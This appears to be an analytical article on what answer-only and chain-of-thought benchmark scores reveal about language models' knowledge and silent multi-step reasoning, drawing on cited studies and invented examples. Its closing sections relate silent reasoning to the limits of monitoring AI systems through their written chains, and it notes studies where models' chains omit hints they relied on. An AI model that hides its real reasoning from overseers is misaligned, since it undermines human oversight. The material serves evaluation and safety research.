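Models beat chance when they see only the options and answer without reasoning, so answer-only scores already include some help from the options. Written steps seem to add only a little to that help when the question is hidden. They probably help more when the model has both the question and the options, because it can then test each listed value, as in the acid and alkali example. This would explain why Raman and colleagues found much larger effects than Balepur and colleagues. It also means that some of the gap on calculation questions may come from checking options. Chandak and colleagues' rankings suggest that models differ in how much the options help them.

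Neither Raman nor Chandak and their colleagues measured how much the options help in the answer-only setting. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* by combining the options from groups of related questions into one list, so that five questions about a passage shared 20 options. The models had to match each question to its answer with thinking off, or at its lowest setting for two models that can't turn it off.

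On QuALITY, a reading test, this lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 95.5% to 92.3% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 70.4% to 46.7%. The longer list makes lucky guesses rarer, but by the guessing formula this accounts for only about 8 of the 24 points Qwen lost. When the researchers filled the list with answers to unrelated questions instead, every model did at least as well as on the ordinary test, so the list's length doesn't explain the rest of the drop.

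The change also reversed some rankings. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 26B scored 72.5% with ordinary options, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 69.1%. With combined options, Gemma scored 51.8% and Flash-Lite 59.7%. Both gaps are larger than the 3 points by which scores varied when the researchers regrouped the questions. Answer-only rankings can therefore depend on how well each model eliminates options.

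Options can also make chain of thought look worse. HiToM tests whether a model can follow what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* gives Qwen3-8B's scores on it in all four combinations:

| Format | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With options | 55.7 | 48.1 | −7.6 |
| Without options | 51.0 | 62.9 | +11.9 |

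The paper attributes the result to the model's habit of starting from the listed answers, but the 2,048-token limit may also have contributed. The wrong replies of another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, were mostly 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, or roughly 2,048 tokens. Because questions had as many as 15 options, the limit may have cut off some replies before they reached an answer.

Showing the options only after the reasoning helped on HiToM, but not on two other tests of the same kind. The questions on those two tests were more open-ended, and a model could reach a reasonable answer that wasn't on the list.

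## What each score shows about knowledge and reasoning

An answer-only score can reflect reasoning as well as knowledge, because recent models can do a good deal of reasoning without writing anything. The gap between the answer-only and chain-of-thought scores is also an imperfect measure of reasoning, because the steps a model writes aren't always how it reached its answer. Many people still use the answer-only score to measure knowledge and the gap to measure reasoning, which is plausible because written steps help most with calculation and formal logic.

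### The four outcomes

If an evaluator scores the same questions in both settings, each question has one of four outcomes. Let a, b, c and d be the number of questions with each outcome, out of n in total:

| | Right with chain of thought | Wrong with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the answer-only setting | a | c |
| Wrong in the answer-only setting | b | d |

answer-only accuracy = (a + c)/n

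chain-of-thought accuracy = (a + b)/n

gap = (b − c)/n

The two published scores give the difference between b and c, but neither number by itself. Two invented models show how much this can hide. They sit the same exam of 1,000 questions with four options each:

| Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both settings | 590 | 480 |
| Right only with chain of thought | 110 | 220 |
| Right only in the answer-only setting | 10 | 120 |
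| Wrong in both settings | 290 | 180 |
| Answer-only score | 60% | 60% |
| Chain-of-thought score | 70% | 70% |

When the models write out steps, Model 1 still correctly answers nearly all the questions it got right without them, while Model 2 misses a fifth of those it got right. Model 2 is also right in at least one setting on 820 questions, compared with 710 for Model 1. These differences don't show up in the common reading, under which the two models know equally much and reason equally well.

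Some of Model 2's changes could be luck. If a model guesses blindly in both settings on 16 four-option questions, we expect it to get one right both times, three right only with steps, three right only without them, and nine wrong both times. Model 2 was wrong both times on 180 questions, so it could have guessed blindly on at most about 320. Guessing would then account for about 60 questions in each of the two middle rows. The other 60 that it got right only without steps need another explanation.

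Each outcome has several possible causes:

| Outcome | What it suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both settings | The model can reach the answer without writing | A memorised question, clues in the options, luck |
| Right only with chain of thought | Writing helped | A luckier attempt, an unreadable answer-only reply |
| Right only in the answer-only setting | The steps led the model astray | A lucky guess the first time, a chain cut off by the token limit |
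| Wrong in both settings | The model can't answer the question | A misleading question, an error in the answer key |

Asking each question ten times in each setting would separate chance differences between the settings from stable ones. But even perfect measurements wouldn't separate knowledge from reasoning. A model that gets a question right in both settings may have recalled the answer or worked it out silently, and one that gets it wrong in both may lack a necessary fact or have misused it.

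### Multi-step questions answered immediately

Researchers call a question "two-hop" when answering its second part requires the answer to its first. An example is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model is unlikely to have read this answer in one place, so a correct immediate reply is evidence that it combined the two facts without writing out the steps.

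In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt built a set of such questions from atomic numbers, ages at death, prize winners and US states. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. Some prompts also included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler between the question and the answer.

| Model | Two facts, no filler | Two facts, filler | Three facts, no filler | Three facts, filler |
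|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, answered only 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, even with its best prompt. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's scores are a little less certain than Claude's because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of its replies and counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong, but the service could have failed to report some reasoning.

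Repeating the question raises answer-only scores about as much as adding filler does. With no solved examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% on related questions that ask for the sum of two facts when each question appeared once, and 84.7% when it appeared five times. An answer-only score therefore depends on how much text the model processes between first reading the question and answering, even if that text contains no reasoning.

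The older models that gained nothing from filler included Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, according to tests that *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites.

### What happens during the filler

Researchers can examine the internal computations of open-weight models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave two such models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, rows of dots, numbers or letters before the answer. Neither model had been trained to write long chains of thought, as reasoning models are.

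| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two atomic numbers | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Give the last letter of a name found in two steps | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

The equations include all the values the model needs, so the large gains on them can't come from recalling more facts. Filler before the question didn't help, and scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones. The effect isn't universal, since Qwen 3 480B gained 4 points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

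The researchers then converted the model's internal state at each layer and each dot into probabilities for the next token. When DeepSeek added two atomic numbers correctly, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it got the sum wrong, both atomic numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not. The model had recalled the two facts but failed to add them. An answer-only exam would mark this as wrong, and people would commonly interpret the error as missing knowledge.

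To check that the model was using these hidden values, Brauer and colleagues copied the internal states at the dots from one question to another that added the same number to a different fact. With 100 dots, the model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's most probable tokens. The dots therefore carried information that affected the answer, though other things clearly affected it too.

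### The newest models

GPT-6 Astra rejects requests to switch its reasoning off, but a model can still use no reasoning tokens at a low effort setting. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* set the effort to low and told the model to answer from recall. In its tests with filler, the interface reported zero reasoning tokens for all of the roughly 71,000 replies.

Without reasoning tokens, Astra scored 89.4% on 188 questions from GPQA Diamond and 77.1% on 897 competition mathematics problems. Also without them, it scored 97% on GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems written to resemble GSM8K. Counting to 500 before answering raised its competition score by 12.4 points and its GPQA score by 3.7, but on a test of numerical strategy, even ten filler numbers lowered its score by 14 points.

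These results are a serious problem for the idea that the gap measures reasoning. With reasoning on, Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, according to an OpenAI table reproduced by the software company Vellum. That makes its gap about 6.6 points, or 2.9 if the answer-only prompt includes filler. Qwen3-32B's gap on the same exam is 13.8 points. If the gap measured reasoning, Qwen3-32B would be about twice as good at reasoning as Astra, which solves most competition problems without writing out any reasoning.

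The gain in score from chain-of-thought doesn't measure reasoning ability, partly because Astra's answer-only score leaves little room for improvement. Written reasoning removes about 62% of Astra's errors and 30% of Qwen3-32B's. But the share of errors removed doesn't measure reasoning ability either, because it also misses any reasoning the model did without writing it down.

Might Astra simply remember the competition problems? Subramani suspected so and wrote 24 new prompts, most of them long chains of facts, to find out. One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one after whom Belgrade's airport is named. Harder versions don't mention Belgrade, and the model has to identify the city first:

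| What the question names | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube, and the capital furthest downstream on it | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm, and the longest river through it | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birthplace, and the longest river through it | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Each row shows results for a single question asked many times, and Subramani chose these questions as some of the most instructive, so the percentages don't apply to other questions. But the questions were newly written, so Astra probably didn't succeed by memorising the answers. The fall from 100% to 20% fits the idea that each extra fact adds a step the model has to do internally.

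Silent reasoning still has limits. In the same set of tests where Astra scored 89.4% on GPQA, it solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are similar to sudoku but involve arithmetic. Solving such puzzles usually requires trying a number, following its consequences and going back if it fails.

### Knowing both facts is not enough

A wrong answer under answer-only scoring doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models which had learned both facts correctly could combine them only if the second fact was of a kind they had been trained to combine.

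How a model learned the facts also affects whether it can combine them without writing out its reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that no model could have seen the combined answer. Without written reasoning, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The result may not hold for newer models, but it shows that silent reasoning isn't a single skill that a model either has or lacks.

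### Memorised questions

A model may also get a question right because the question and its answer were in its training data. Such answers raise the answer-only score but are not evidence of subject knowledge or reasoning ability.

Suppose a model has memorised a share m of an exam and always reproduces those answers. On the other questions it scores A without steps and C with them:

answer-only score = m + (1 − m)A

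chain-of-thought score = m + (1 − m)C

gap = (1 − m)(C − A)

With m at 20%, A at 50% and C at 70%, the model scores 60% answer-only and 76% with chain of thought. Memorisation has added 10 points to the answer-only score and cut the gap between the two scores from 20 points to 16, so anyone relying on the common reading would credit the model with more knowledge and less reasoning than it has. Memorisation can also make the ranking of two models depend on the setting. A model with no memorised questions that scores 57% answer-only and 77% with chain of thought would rank below this one in the first setting and above it in the second.

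In the four-outcome table, memorised questions mostly count as right in both settings, so they can't be told apart from questions the model understands. Reordering the options exposes a model that remembers only the letter, but not one that remembers the wording of the answer. New questions are a better check until they get into training data.

This problem is subtler in multi-step questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" correctly without working out the year, either because it has often seen her name and the country's together or because the United States is a common answer. Yang and colleagues therefore left out questions whose starting name and answer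 might have appeared together in training.

### Changing the steps to see if the answer changes

The second half of the common reading assumes that written steps produce the answer. Researchers can test this by altering a finished chain and making the model answer from the altered version. Chen and colleagues, whose test without any chain appeared earlier, also shuffled the chains and replaced their contents. These are the scores on GPQA Diamond when the model had to answer at once:

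| What the model received | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own chain | 58.1 | 71.2 | 78.8 |
| The chain with its lines in random order | 55.6 | 71.2 | 78.8 |
| The chain with all its words in random order | 48.0 | 55.6 | 69.7 |
| Random tokens | 28.3 | 36.9 | 49.5 |
| No chain | 35.9 | 44.4 | 47.0 |

All three models scored 22 to 32 points lower without the content of the chain, and putting random tokens in its place did not make up the loss. But changing the order of the lines hardly affected the scores, so the models weren't following the argument from start to finish when they answered.

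On AIME 2025, the researchers also hid parts of GPT-OSS-120B's chains. The model scored 91.3% with the full chain and 96.0% with every letter hidden. That difference could be partly chance, since there were only 30 distinct problems. The score fell to 73.3% when they hid the correct answer wherever it appeared, and to zero when they hid all the digits. Adding the sentence "Thus answer: 123." three times as often as the true answer occurred made no difference.

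This is weaker evidence against written reasoning than it may seem, because a finished chain usually states its result, often several times, and a model can find it even when the text is shuffled. The model still had to write the steps in some order to get that result. The false answer was also easy to dismiss, because it was the same number for every problem and was unrelated to the steps. A more demanding test would be to change one intermediate value and check whether the final answer changes.

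DeepSeek scored 47.0% without a chain of thought. After adjusting for blind guessing among four options, that score corresponds to knowing or silently working out about 29% of the answers. On those questions, a chain of thought may only explain an answer the model could already give. On AIME, the model scored zero without a chain, so it needed the written work. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tamera Lanham and others, which also found that models' reliance on their written reasoning varied greatly between tasks.

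Other tests give the model an outside reason for its choice, such as a hint in the prompt. In one study cited by Brauer and colleagues, reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time in many settings, but much more often in others. Exams don't normally contain such hints, but a memorised answer or a suspiciously long option could influence the model in the same way, and a reader of the chain might not be able to tell.

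Extra tokens can also raise a score regardless of their meaning, as the repeated "Let me think." did for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Marking the explanation as well

*Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, marked the reasoning as well as the answer. It tested 21 models from three families on GPQA and on 500 questions about Amazon's cloud computing services. A model got a mark only if it chose the right option and gave a sound derivation and a justification for each option. Every model's score fell by 10 to 45 points.

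Models could only lose marks under the new rule, so the informative result is the size of the drop. This depends partly on how strict the marking was. A model that solves a problem correctly but can't explain why one of the wrong options is wrong has a gap in its knowledge, but it didn't guess. Still, a 45-point drop is hard to explain by strictness alone, and it suggests that right answers often come with explanations that don't support them.

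The study doesn't rule out that written steps help, because even a flawed chain can bring a model closer to the answer than it would get without one. A good explanation also doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way, because it could have chosen the option first and justified it afterwards. Marking explanations is most useful when people, such as students or doctors, will rely on the explanation itself.

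### What the subject pattern does support

The common reading has better support as a claim about questions than as a claim about models. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 24 exams into those that mainly require recall and those that mainly require inference or calculation. They sorted the exams by design rather than by results, to avoid labeling a task "reasoning" just because it showed a large gap between the two scores. Asking for written steps raised the average reasoning score for 14 of the 16 models and the average knowledge score for nine, but only the change in reasoning scores was statistically significant.

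In the same study, the researchers found further evidence for this by training a simple classifier to predict the correct option from a model's internal state just before it answered. For three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the classifier did much better on SciQ, a set of school science questions, than on MathQA or the logic questions of LogiQA. With Qwen2.5-7B, it beat always choosing the most common letter by 69 points on SciQ, 22 on the biomedical set BioMixQA, 18 on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA. So before they wrote anything, these models had the answer available for many recall questions but few calculation questions.

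Neither result clearly supports the common interpretation. The reasoning group included free-form mathematics, where a model has no answer options to use, so the groups differ in format as well as subject. Qwen's results on BioMixQA and LogiQA are also too close to suggest two separate kinds of question. A small classifier may also miss information that the model can use.

If a model's chain-of-thought score is 30 points higher than its answer-only score in mathematics but only 1 point higher in history, under the same prompts and marking, we can reasonably conclude that the mathematics questions need more working than the model can do without writing it out. We can't compare models this way, because a model with a smaller gap in mathematics may be worse at written reasoning, better at unwritten reasoning, or more familiar with the questions.

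### Controls that would make the inference sounder

The most useful addition would be matched recall questions, which ask for each fact in a multi-step question separately. In this invented example, a model faces 1,000 two-step questions:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows both facts when asked separately | 800 |
| Of those 800, right without written steps | 240 |
| Of those 800, right with written steps | 720 |

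Suppose a model knows the facts needed for 800 of 1,000 exam questions. It combines them correctly in 30% of those cases when it must answer immediately and in 90% when it can write out its reasoning, and it gets none of the other 200 questions right in either setting. Its answer-only score is 24%, which is 48 points below its chain-of-thought score. The answer-only score is low mainly because the model often fails to combine facts silently, not because it knows little. An evaluator who tests recall of the facts separately should ask each question several times, because models sometimes need to reason to retrieve a fact they have stored.

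Forcing the model to give only an answer, and counting any hidden reasoning tokens as output, keeps written-out reasoning out of the answer-only score. To measure how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning, an evaluator should also test it with filler or a repeated question, and report the scores with and without the added text.

Asking for free-form answers removes the help that the options give. Where this isn't practical, an evaluator can replace the correct option with "none of the above". Wang and colleagues did this with six models on SciQ and MathQA. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option made little difference on SciQ, but when it replaced the correct answer, accuracy dropped sharply for every model. Writing out steps reduced the drop for some models on MathQA, including Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3, but Llama 3.1's accuracy still fell a lot. Models may also tend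 to avoid "none of the above", so the test probably overstates how much they depend on recognising the right option.

### Choosing a setting

Answer-only scoring is usually the better choice for tracking a base model during training. It takes little compute, letter probabilities have no sampling noise, and a base model may not yet be able to write useful steps. However, the questions should mostly need one step. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether newly trained models could find a person's year of birth in a text. When the text gave the year directly, every model scored at least 99.1%. When models had to go through a second person to find it, most stayed close to random guessing. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. A developer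 who tracked training with two-step questions could therefore see flat scores for months while the model was learning a great deal.

Very small models often fail at symbol binding, which means linking each option to its letter, so comparing the probabilities of the options' text can detect progress earlier. For mathematics, prompts with worked solutions make sense once the model can imitate them.

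Someone choosing a model to deploy should test it the way people will use it, with the same prompt, effort setting and token limit. The answer-only score matters little if users will see long, reasoned replies, and the chain-of-thought score may be irrelevant if the application needs an answer within a second. A multiple-choice exam is a poor guide to how a model will perform in a service where questions come without answer options. The four-outcome table becomes useful if the application can send some questions to a fast mode and others to a reasoning mode. Model 2 in the example could then score up to 82%, compared with 71% for Model 1, but only if the application always chose the right mode for each question.

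The third purpose is to estimate what a model can do without visible reasoning. This matters to people who monitor AI systems by reading their chains of thought, since they can't read work that a model does internally. The estimate should use forced or verified answer-only scores on new questions that need several steps. Evaluators should also use prompts meant to bring out the model's best performance. A low score under one plain prompt is weak evidence of the model's limit, because filler alone added 14 points to Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score.

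*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tries to put such results on a single scale: the time people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time without written reasoning. Its 31 sets of short-answer tasks gave an estimate of 2.5 hours, with no reliable upper limit because Astra scored almost perfectly on so many of them. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, and their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. The 19-minute estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed failures.

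Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* takes a different approach, based on a model's design. It builds on a definition by Google DeepMind researchers, who proposed measuring the longest sequence of dependent computations that never passes through readable text. For an ordinary transformer, this length depends largely on the number of layers. Some newer designs, called looped transformers, send each token through the same layers more than once. Raschka, who writes about model design, thinks it highly likely that GPT-6 Astra works this way, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

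A model's depth limits how many steps it can do silently, but only tests on the model itself can measure how many it actually does. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 answered fewer than a tenth of Greenblatt's two-hop questions, while Astra can sometimes chain four or five facts, so most of the improvement probably comes from better use of the available depth.
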